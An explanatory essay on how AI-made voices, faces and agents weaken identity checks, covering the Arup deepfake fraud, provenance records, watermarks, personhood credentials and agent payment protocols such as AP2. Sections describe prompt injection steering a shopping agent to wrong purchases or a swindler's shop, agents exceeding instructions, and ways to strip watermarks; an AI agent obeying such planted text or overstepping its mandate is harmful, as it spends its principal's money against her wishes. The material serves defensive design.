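Call signing and email checks can't show whether a voice or face is real. Until recently few people needed to ask, because imitating a particular person's voice took an unusually good mimic, and faking their face on video took a film studio. AI can now do both from recordings that many people have already put online. Images, sound, video and documents that AI has generated or altered are called synthetic media.

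### The checks that got weaker

A mother who recognises her daughter's voice on the telephone is authenticating the caller. In distress scams, swindlers exploit this by using a cloned voice to say that a relative is in trouble and needs money. Railwaymen's wives received the same story by telegram, but a telegram couldn't imitate the husband's voice.

Seeing someone on video used to be stronger evidence of identity than hearing their voice. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not quite match the words, or the interviewer hears a cough but does not see the applicant cough. The applicants usually seem to want access to the employer's computer network more than the salary.

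Some banks recognise customers by voice. Their software reduces a recording to a set of measurements and accepts the caller if these are close enough to the ones stored when the customer enrolled. Banks can measure how often a stranger passes by accident, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Personhood credentials* that this measure ignores deliberate imitation. They also warned that software could copy a person's tone and speech patterns from very little audio. Still, British losses to telephone banking fraud were low in 2025, so cloned voices had not made these checks useless there.

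Companies that open accounts online often ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. A passport's paper, printing and chip make it hard to forge, but a photograph captures none of these properly, so the company has to judge an image that AI could have made. A criminal may not need AI at all. Adler and colleagues note that photos of real people holding their passports are for sale.

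### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, telling him to carry out a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he had doubts at first but put them aside after joining a video conference with people he took to be the finance chief and other colleagues. According to the South China Morning Post, he was told to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

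Police received a report on 29 January and concluded that everyone on the call except the victim was an imitation. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the scammers had copied the real people's voices from video and audio on YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). He also said the videos were prerecorded and did not respond to the victim, so an unexpected question might have exposed them. Police had made no arrests by early February. Building's *Cyber attack believed to have originated in Hong Kong* reported that Arup later confirmed the use of fake voices and images, so the evidence that AI was used does not rest on the victim's account alone.

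The same people sent the message and arranged the video call, so the call was no more an independent check on the message than a forged letter of advice is on a forged bill. The worker had reason to think he had checked, because the message and the call came by different routes. If he had telephoned the finance chief on a number from the company directory, he would have reached the real one.

### How much fraud uses AI?

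In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. It did not use this label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures cannot show a trend. The label means only that a complaint contains a reference to AI. The count could therefore include someone who lost money to a fake AI trading program that used no AI, and would miss someone who never realised that a voice was cloned.

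Most of the money, $632 million, went to investment scams. The FBI describes swindlers using AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make videos of celebrities recommending an investment. Scams that imitate someone the victim knows took much less. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams. Businesses lost $30 million to email compromise involving AI, in only 135 complaints, and Arup's loss alone was nearly as large.

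People aged 60 and over reported 39 per cent of the AI-related losses and 37 per cent of all losses, so these figures give little sign that AI fraud affects older people more than other fraud does.

### Can people or software tell?

Listeners are not very good at detecting cloned voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that participants thought a cloned voice and the real speaker were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as artificial about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The speakers were strangers, and a mother might do better with her own daughter's voice. But in a scam call she would also be frightened, and nobody would have told her to expect fake voices.

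Detection software does well on the kinds of fakes its makers trained it on, but worse on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested it on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The best freely available detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The fakes in the test are now two years old, and both the generators and the detectors have changed since.

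When fakes are rare, even a very good detector can flag far more real customers than fakes. Suppose one in 10,000 calls to a bank uses a cloned voice, and the bank's software catches 95 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real customers. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 clones but also flag 9,999 real customers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged callers would be a fake. The bank could reasonably ask all flagged callers for more evidence, but it could hardly refuse to serve them.

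### Following one photograph

Another approach is to give genuine files evidence of where they came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for provenance records, which are attached to a media file and contain signed information about its origin and how it was changed.

Suppose a loss adjuster photographs a flooded shop with a camera that follows the standard. The camera runs the image data through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short value called a hash. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, and nobody should be able to find a second image with the same hash. The camera writes a record containing the hash, the time and the type of device, and signs it with a private key. It then stores the record in the image file, with a certificate for the key.

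Back at the office, the adjuster crops a passer-by out of the photo. This changes the image's hash, so the camera's record no longer matches it. Her editing software checks that record and writes a new one, which lists the crop, gives the new hash and includes the camera's record. The software signs the new record with its own key.

The insurer calculates the hash of the file it has received and compares it with the one in the newest record. It then checks the signature, and whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. It cannot recalculate the first hash because it doesn't have the uncropped photograph. For that step it relies on the editing software to have checked the original and described the changes honestly. The results for several versions would be:

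| What the insurer receives | Result |
|---|---|
| The original file | Valid record from the camera |
| The crop, saved with software that follows the standard | Valid record, which lists the crop |
| The crop, saved with software that leaves the old record in place | The hash does not match |
| A screenshot of the photograph | No record |
| A fake flood on a computer screen, photographed with the same camera | Valid record from the camera |

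Someone can easily strip the record, as the screenshot shows. Websites and messaging services may also discard it when they compress an image, much as older telephone equipment drops the signature from a call. The adjuster's photograph then looks like one that never had a record, so the insurer can't treat a missing record as a sign of fraud. It could give its own adjusters cameras that sign photographs and refuse any unsigned ones they send. But a newspaper that takes pictures from the public would have to turn away most of its honest contributors if it applied the same rule.

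One remedy is to keep a copy of the record in a database and hide its reference number in the picture, so that a checker can find the record. But a forger could copy the hidden number onto another picture, so the checker still has to compare the two pictures.

The photographed screen is a harder problem because the camera did take that picture and nobody altered it afterwards. Some cameras also record distance, which could reveal a flat screen, but the signature alone is evidence only about the file, not about whether the shop flooded.

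### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, usually added by the AI system that made it. In one well-known design for text, before the model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, called green and red. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green words.

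In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7 (half the square root of 200). A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above average, and fewer than one ordinary text in 50,000 would reach it by chance.

Paraphrasing removes much of this evidence. If a rewrite keeps only half of the model's word choices, about half of the replacements will be green, and the expected count drops to 115. About one in 50 ordinary texts would have at least that many green words. Short messages are hard to identify even without a rewrite, and a demand for money can be as short as 20 words. At that length, a message with the same proportion of green words as the original text would have 13, but about one in eight ordinary messages would have at least 13.

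Watermarking software spreads faint changes throughout a picture or sound file, and a detector looks for the pattern. Someone can try to remove the watermark by adding noise, compressing the file or having another AI model redraw the picture. Adler and colleagues point out that with some models that anyone can download, users can delete the watermarking step from the code. A watermark is therefore good evidence that content came from a particular AI system, but its absence is very poor evidence that a person made the content.

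### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. The law defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

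These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking output, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the delay did not cover the labelling of deepfakes. Both duties now apply to old and new systems. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

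The law requires marking that is effective, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", but it does not prescribe one technique. This leaves it open to argument whether a watermark that paraphrasing can remove is good enough. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models, and experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

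A swindler will not label his own deepfake. If he uses a mainstream tool, the marking duty could still expose the fake, because the tool should mark every customer's output. But the victim's phone or bank would have to check for the mark, and the swindler can switch to a tool that doesn't add one. The rules are better suited to honest publishers and to fakes that spread widely enough for a platform to examine them.

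### Live faces and signed documents

A company that verifies identity online checks that a real person is in front of the camera and that this person matches the document. The first check is often called a liveness test. The software may ask the applicant to turn their head, or it may flash colours from the screen and look for the right reflections on their skin. The movements or colours should be unpredictable, like the random number that a card terminal sends to a chip, so that an attacker can't prepare a response.

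Adler and colleagues quote guidance from NIST that suggested asking applicants to move their heads or eyes to show that a video was live. A printed photograph or an old video fails this test, but a deepfake that copies its operator's movements may pass, and they argue that lifelike avatars have made the advice outdated. An attacker can also install software that imitates a camera and feed the fake straight into the application. Companies therefore try to confirm that the video came from the phone's own camera, so part of the check is now on the device rather than the face.

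Government credentials give the company better evidence than a photograph of a document. A modern passport has a chip containing the holder's details and portrait, digitally signed by the country that issued it. The applicant holds the passport against a phone, which reads the chip and checks the signature. If someone has edited the portrait, it won't match the signature. Many chips also hold a private key that never leaves them. The phone can send such a chip a random number to sign, which a copied chip can't do because it lacks the key.

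This still leaves the problem of Elmer Kidd's impostor, who had genuine army papers that belonged to someone else. The company has to compare the signed portrait with the face on the camera, so it needs the live-presence test after all. But the attacker now has to both steal a real passport and produce a convincing moving face to match it.

Some governments also issue credentials that people can use online without showing their face each time. Estonians can sign important contracts with their national identity card. A digital wallet on a phone works similarly, using a private key to answer a website's challenge, and some designs let the holder prove a single fact, such as being over 18. These systems shift some of the risk to the device and its holder, because thieves can steal phones and talk people into approving requests. They help a worker on a video call only if the employer has given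 staff a way to use them there.

### Hanging up and calling back

The simplest defence is for the person who receives the request to end the call and ring the supposed caller on a number they already had. They don't have to judge whether the voice is real, because even a perfect clone does not let a fraudster redirect the new call.

The swindler may have taken over that number by persuading a phone company to move it to his own SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about this in 2025, with losses of $17 million, though it takes much more work than cloning a voice. A company can strengthen the check by requiring a second employee to approve large payments and make the call. The rule has to apply to requests from senior managers too. The secrecy of the Arup transaction gave the worker a reason not to consult anyone, and a firm should want a second person to see requests like that.

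Families can agree on a password for emergencies. The relative who answers the call asks for it, and the caller has to give it. It should not be a pet's name or anything else that appears online, and the family should replace it after using it on a call, since anyone listening could reuse it. It is better than a mother's maiden name in one respect, because no school or insurer has a copy.

A daughter who really has been in an accident may be too frightened to remember the family's code word, and her parents will not want to leave her stranded. Judge Manning had the same worry about travellers who telegraphed for money. Her parents can still check, without refusing to help, by calling her back or ringing a friend who is with her.

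Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much fraud these habits prevent, since people rarely file a complaint when a call exposes a swindler. The closest evidence is still Dickinson's, on people who checked telegrams before they paid.

### A person, but which one?

Many websites don't need to know who their users are. A forum may only want to stop one scammer from running 500 accounts, each with an AI-generated face and life story. Adler and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed personhood credentials for this purpose. A holder could show a website that a real person is behind an account without giving their name.

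An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a person who has not already received one of its credentials. It might use a passport or tax number, or scan part of the body. The applicant then stores the credential on a phone. When a website asks for the credential, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

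The website also needs to recognise someone who returns to open a second account. The phone can combine a secret number with the website's name to produce a pseudonym, which is always the same for that person on that website and different everywhere else. The website can therefore limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned. Two websites that compare their lists can't match the pseudonyms, and neither can the issuer.

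The proposal depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. AI could do neither in 2024, though AI models have since found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Relying on these limits makes the proposal sturdier than asking users to do something that computers find difficult, since such tests get weaker as AI improves. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) gives the example of Idena, a blockchain that uses a kind of Turing test to establish that its participants are human.

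A personhood credential would not have helped Arup's finance worker. The swindler could have held a valid one, because it shows only that he is a person, not that he is the chief financial officer. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential can't confirm whose likeness someone is using. It would mainly limit the scale of fraud. A romance swindler could still let an AI run his one verified account, but he could no longer open hundreds.

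That limit holds only if people keep their credentials to themselves. Someone who needs money might sell one, or verify accounts all day and pass them to a bot's owner. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular checks, and websites to cap the number of accounts opened with each credential. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which analyses a system of this kind, acknowledges that a holder can still give an AI a verified account. It warns that the limit in practice depends on what an identity costs and who will sell one.

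Users can also lose privacy even when the mathematics is sound. In the system that *Clear Human Web* analyses, users collect a supply of single-use tokens, and the issuer sees when they return for more. If someone returns just as they visit a website, the issuer and the website can combine their records and greatly narrow down who the visitor might be. Each token names its issuer, so one from a national government reveals the user's country. Hiding which of several issuers supplied a token is still a research problem.

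Systems that scan the body carry a further risk, because people can't replace their eyes after a data breach. World ID, which is already in use, checks irises with a device called the Orb to prevent anyone from enrolling twice. *BioBind* (2026) describes two ways World ID may later check that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled. One compares faces on the user's phone. The other, still a draft in October 2026, would compare them on an isolated part of a cloud server, which would have access to the raw images.

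Some people would have no credential to show. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find it particularly hard to get or keep one. Iris scans would not fully solve this because some people have no iris, as *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out. The paper also argues that consent means nothing without a workable way to opt out. If a website only gives verified users a badge, unverified users can still take part, but readers may start to dismiss what they write.

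Issuers would also gain power over who can speak. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could make extra ones for itself. Websites would gain power too, because a ban tied to a person is much harder to escape than one tied to an email address, even when the ban is a mistake. In response, Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. If a website accepted credentials from ten issuers, a swindler could have up to ten accounts, but a person refused by one issuer could apply to the other nine.

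## How can an AI agent prove whom it acts for?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a customer asks one to buy a pair of limited-edition trainers for no more than $200. The shop that receives the order has no voice or face to judge, and a personhood credential would show only that some person was involved. The shop needs to know which software is acting, who operates it, whom it represents, and what that person has allowed it to do.

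A shop that recognises an AI program still doesn't know which customer sent it, because one program may serve thousands. Even if the shop knows that a reputable company runs the program for a real customer, that customer may have asked it only to compare prices, not to buy anything. Delegation means giving a person or an agent limited authority to act on one's behalf, and ordinary logins are a poor way to specify those limits.

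### Why not lend it a password?

The customer could give the agent her password for the shop's website. The shop would see an ordinary login and record every order as if she had placed it herself. A password can't limit the agent to spending $200 or to buying trainers. To stop the agent, she would have to change the password. If the agent had typed it into a fake website, a thief could do anything she could do on her account. Rifkin's theft with a valid bank code showed that someone can know a secret without having permission to use it.

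Many websites already let people connect an app without giving it their password, using a standard called OAuth 2.0. The user approves the app, and the website gives it a token, a string of characters that the app presents with each request. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, explains that OAuth suits agents poorly because it is designed for a user who is there to consent and is dealing with one app and one service. An agent may work overnight and pass parts of the job to other agents. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse the user's own token or giving it a permanent key with broad powers, and in both cases the records no longer show who did what.

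The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, offers a partial remedy called on-behalf-of flows. The agent exchanges the user's token for a separate one, so it no longer has to impersonate her. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds on the same standards and addresses the problem that an agent's identifier, like a staff number, may mean something only to the organisation that issued it. An agent that deals with strangers also needs a global identifier, which other organisations can trace to the issuer and confirm with it.

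*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes rules for passing authority along a chain of agents. A customer's agent with a $200 spending limit could let a second agent look up prices, but couldn't let it spend $300. The service receiving the request has to check every link in the chain. The proposal also advises against shared secrets for agents and recommends a time limit on each delegation. But developers don't yet have a common format for these chains. According to *AI Identity*, a NIST project on software and AI identity has identified this gap as an obstacle to companies adopting agents.

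### Naming the agent

Several researchers have proposed giving AI agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching them to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, so that investigators could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) compared them to aircraft identifiers, which distinguish one Boeing 747 from another and also lead to information about that aircraft model. For an AI system, the equivalent of one aircraft might be a single chat session, because two sessions with the same model can have different users and instructions.

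An identifier would be most useful after something has gone wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that splits a harmful task among several sub-agents. Each part may look innocent, but a shared identifier could link the sub-agents to the agent that created them. The paper also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

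An identifier by itself is only a claim, like the number on a caller ID display. The recipient needs a way to check that the sender has a right to use it.

### Signing web requests

Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by the name the software sends or by its internet address. Anyone can copy the name, and an address may belong to a cloud company that rents it to one customer after another. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a replacement called Web Bot Auth. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

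The company behind the shopping agent publishes its public keys at a web address it controls. When the agent asks the shop for a page, it sends that address, an expiry time and a signature made with the matching private key. The shop fetches the public keys, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. It can then recognise the same visitor next time and decide how many requests to allow.

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. As Meunier and Major acknowledge, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Similarly, a swindler's email can pass DKIM for the swindler's own domain. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and start using another.

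The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. But it allows an agent to sign just the name of the website it is visiting, so anyone who copies the signature can use it to request any page there until it expires. Agents can prevent this by signing the details of each request, though the draft does not require it. The draft also provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The company can remove the key from its published list, but websites will keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies of the list, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example.

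Web Bot Auth is in use but unfinished. In August 2026 it was still Meunier and Major's own proposal, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published its first version in September. According to *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog, Cloudflare already checks the signatures, and the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an agent's operator can state its identity and purpose, but a website would still have to decide whether to believe it.

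### One purchase, step by step

None of this shows the shop what the customer wants to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to record what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for buying $199 gold trainers with a limit of $200.

The agent first turns the customer's request into two documents called mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The payment mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop, and only for a purchase that the checkout mandate covers. A program with no AI model in it shows the customer both documents and asks for her fingerprint or something similar. If she agrees, the program signs them and gives them to the agent. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

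The customer can now leave. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent fills a basket and the shop replies with a signed offer, here for $199. The agent then writes a second pair of mandates for this offer and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the offer, so nobody can use them to pay for a different basket.

The agent sends both payment mandates to the company that holds the customer's card details, such as a digital wallet provider. That company checks the signatures, the payee and whether $199 is within the limit, then issues a payment token for this purchase. The agent passes the token to the shop with both checkout mandates. The shop checks that the hash matches its latest offer, and that the shoes, the quantity and the shop are what the customer approved. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

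The $200 limit is in the payment mandate, so the shop doesn't have to check it itself. This is useful because a shop that knew the most a customer would pay might be tempted to charge that amount.

| Credential | Who signs or issues it | Its limits | How to withdraw it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's mandates | The customer's wallet, or the agent's company | One hour in the sample; usable only with the agent's key | Through the agent's app, if it has a way to do so |
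| The agent's mandates | The agent | One offer from one shop | The shop or wallet provider can reject them |
| The payment token | The wallet provider | One purchase | The wallet provider can cancel it |

Withdrawing a mandate is the weakest part of the scheme. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, but its specification doesn't cover other ways to manage them. A customer who thinks her agent has gone wrong may therefore have to stop it through the same company's app. The mandate's expiry time protects her better. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish. In the sample records, the agent signs its last mandate 19 seconds after the customer's mandates are created, but hers remain valid for an hour. A mandate to buy shoes when the price drops might have to last for weeks.

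The agent might also use one mandate several times before the first purchase goes through, so a $200 limit could allow several $200 purchases. The specification requires the agent's ordinary code to prevent this. Wallet providers may also refuse overlapping payments, but they don't have to. The customer would be safer if providers refused them, because the agent itself may be faulty.

The limit's units must also be clear. AP2 defines the limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If two programs interpreted the units differently, one would apply a limit 100 times the other's.

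### How the schemes compare

Mastercard developed a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google and made it compatible with AP2. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison, Visa's scheme uses Web Bot Auth to show a shop that an agent is genuine, whereas AP2 records what the customer authorised. A shop could use both, since AP2 leaves the shop to decide which agents to deal with.

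| Proposal | Which software? | Who operates it? | Whom does it represent? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Yes | If the record includes it | If the record includes it | No |
| Delegation based on OpenID | Yes | If the issuer has checked | Yes | Yes |
| Web Bot Auth | Only that it has a published key | No | No | No |
| AP2 | Only that it has the approved key | No | The holder of a card or wallet | Yes, for purchases |

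The payment schemes are also still changing. In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced it would use AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for its own specifications, which its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes as still in development. In the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider standard for online shopping, AP2 is an optional extension. It works only when both the shop and the shopping platform support it (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*).

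Evidence of actual use is limited. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that Google said more than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, but a firm can support the protocol without processing any payments. The sample programs in AP2's documentation use simulated payment companies, and its FAQ places truly agent-led shopping "in the near future". DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, which shows that such payments can work but not how many customers use them.

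### When a genuine agent is misled

An agent reads web pages to do its job, and an attacker can redirect it by planting instructions in a page, which is called prompt injection. AP2's designers assume that preventing this is "infeasible", so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and have ordinary code check that it stays within its limits. If a customer's mandate covers one pair of trainers and planted instructions make the agent order ten handbags, the shop should refuse the order.

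Vaguer requests are harder to protect. If the customer had asked for any comfortable running shoes under $200, a fake review could steer the agent to a bad pair for $199. The signatures would be valid and the price within the limit.

The agent also drafts the mandates. If it has already read a web page written to manipulate it, it may name a swindler's shop as the seller, and the customer has to catch this on the approval screen. Many Western Union customers never read the form that waived identification, and people may be no more careful with a screen they see every day. A shop can send an unclear order back for the customer's approval, but if shops did this often, the agent would save her little effort.

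Agents can also exceed their instructions even when nobody is attacking them. The customer may have told the agent to buy the trainers only if no other shop had them for less. If the agent leaves this condition out of the mandate, the wallet provider can't enforce it. Outside shopping, a suitable limit may be hard to write. An agent that answers a company's email might need permission to discuss payments with suppliers, and a simple spending cap wouldn't stop it from sending one of them false bank details.

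Passing work between agents adds another risk. *AI Identity* notes that OWASP, a software security organisation, lists the abuse of delegation chains among the main dangers of agents. An attacker who can't persuade the agent that controls the money may be able to mislead a less careful agent that the first one trusts.

### Who pays for the agent's mistake?

AP2's designers leave the card networks to decide whether the user, the agent's developer, the shop, the card issuer or the payment company should be held responsible for a bad purchase. They offer the signed mandates as evidence, which AP2's specification describes as "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer can't later deny signing them.

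The case for charging the customer is that she chose the agent, approved the limits and enjoyed the convenience, while the shop delivered what the agent ordered. In a dispute over the uncomfortable $199 shoes, the records would support the shop. This argument has the same weakness as the similar one British banks made about PINs. A signature is evidence that someone used a key, but not that the customer understood what the agent showed her.

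In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs the mandates with its own key after asking for the user's approval. The signature then shows only that the company vouches for the user's consent, and the company may be a party to any dispute.

The agent's company is better placed than the customer to prevent mistakes, because it chooses the model, tests it and can spot an attack that affects many users. On Rogers's principle, it should bear losses that nobody else could reasonably have prevented. But a company that had to refund every disappointing purchase might let its agent buy only from large, familiar shops. A shop or wallet provider that skipped a required check has a weaker claim to a refund from anyone else. The mandates are most useful for showing who skipped a check.

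American law limits how much a cardholder can lose to unauthorised payments. If an agent is misled into making a purchase, the customer's liability may therefore depend largely on whether the purchase counts as unauthorised, even though the customer authorised the agent.

### Anonymous agents and powerful platforms

People can read most websites without giving their names, and they may want the same privacy when an agent reads for them. Someone researching an illness could reasonably object to an identifier that links all the agent's visits. Meunier and Major advise against keys that represent individual people and warn that long-lived identifiers make tracking easier. But their draft doesn't let an agent authenticate itself anonymously, and they suggest that operators who want to remain unidentified use something else.

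They also stress that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is a robot or has something to hide. Website owners can still block unsigned requests, and if enough of them do, signing will no longer be voluntary in practice. Chan's view that identifiers are most justified when agents spend money or contact real people is a sensible compromise. A shop that may have to refund a payment has a better reason to ask for identification than a website that only serves a page.

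A few large companies are shaping these standards. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the FIDO Alliance's group on agent authentication, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, pointed out that donating the protocol, AP2, also helps Google stay deeply involved in the market. AP2's designers argue that without an open standard, large retailers and payment companies would build closed systems, and small shops would struggle to support them all.

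An open standard can still favour large companies if shops trust only a few companies. When the agent's company signs the mandates, each shop has to decide which agent companies to trust, and a small shop may accept only the biggest. In AP2's other version, the customer has a credential from an issuer the shop already trusts, such as her bank, and can use it with many different agents, which gives a new agent company a better chance. Web Bot Auth lets anyone with a web address publish keys, but many websites leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare, whose settings determine which signatures are accepted.

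### If someone could forge the signatures

Web Bot Auth and the payment schemes depend on digital signatures. A computer can easily calculate a public key from a private one, but the reverse is supposed to be impractical. Someone who could calculate a customer's private key from her public one could sign a mandate for any amount in her name. The wallet provider and the shop would find nothing wrong, and her spending limit would be useless because the forger would set his own. The same kind of forgery would threaten call signing, passport chips and provenance records for photographs.

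On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) gave more detail. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than people had thought. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they were there from the start.

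The two companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so the public cannot tell whether any of the agent schemes are affected. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, because these rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

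In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research results that Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to these standards faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticised officials for not saying which algorithms were weak. A bank with thousands of systems would like to know which to replace first, and Soghoian argues that panic makes major upgrades expensive. But naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look while most of its users still depended on it. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted AI cryptography research at the labs, and thinks such a halt is unwise. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

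NIST had been planning a slower change. In March, Regenscheid (2026) presented its proposed timetable, which would discourage the main existing types of digital signature after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. These signatures include the types used in AP2's and Web Bot Auth's examples. NIST included them because of quantum computers, so their inclusion is not evidence about the December findings.

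Engineers had generally treated encryption as more urgent than signatures. A spy can store encrypted messages today and read them years later, but a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts it. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that replacing signatures has now become urgent too. Agent payments add another reason, because the mandates are meant to settle later disputes. If a signature method fails, a dishonest party could forge and backdate a mandate. Dated records held by several independent companies, like the logs that SWIFT relied on, would make this harder.

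### Designing for replacement

More broadly, cryptographers conclude that no system should depend permanently on one algorithm. NIST (2025) uses the term crypto agility for the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and networks while keeping them secure and running. Designers can't predict which algorithm will fail, so this ability helps them avoid rebuilding the whole system in a hurry when one does. NIST published its advice in December 2025, and its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists an updated version from June 2026.

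Web Bot Auth makes part of this easy, because a company can publish a new key beside the old one at the same web address and websites will still recognise its agents. But the websites must also be able to check the new kind of signature, and *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare accepts only one kind. Size is another obstacle. Regenscheid gives a signature size of about 4,600 bytes for the strongest version of one post-quantum standard, roughly 70 times that of a common signature today, and an agent may have to send one with every request.

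Replacing an algorithm can also remove a protection that nobody associated with it. In AP2, payment companies receive a hash of the customer's basket instead of its contents. Without further protection, they might work out what the customer bought by hashing likely baskets until one matched. AP2 prevents this by hashing the shop's signature along with the basket and requiring a type of signature that contains random data. If a new algorithm always produced the same signature for the same basket, the shop would have to add random data separately.

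Adding a better signature algorithm doesn't protect a shop that still accepts the old one, because a forger will use the weaker one. Banks had the same problem when they accepted orders by both telex and SWIFT. The shop is safe only once it refuses the old signatures, but it will then lose orders from honest customers whose agents still use them.

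## How long did past adaptation take, and does the pattern carry over to AI?

The payment schemes for AI agents are little more than a year old, so it is too early to know whether they reduce fraud. Older networks give some idea of how long safeguards can take to do so. Adaptation time here is the time from a service's launch, or its first recorded fraud, to the first safeguard that measurably reduced that fraud. Blank cells in the table mean the evidence is missing.

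| Network | Launch | First recorded fraud | First safeguard | First safeguard with a measured effect | Who bore the loss | One body in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraph money orders | September 1889 | November 1891 | Posted advice, from the launch | Confirming telegram, August 1895 | The Post Office | Yes |
| Interbank messages (SWIFT) | May 1977 | | Message authentication codes | | The banks, under contract | Yes, but each bank ran its own connection |
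| British payment cards | | | PIN | Chip, from 2004 | Customers, shops and banks in dispute; now mostly banks | No |
| American caller ID | | | Ban on deceptive caller ID, December 2010 | Call signing, June 2021 | The people deceived | No |
| Email | | | Optional sender checks | | The people and firms deceived | No |

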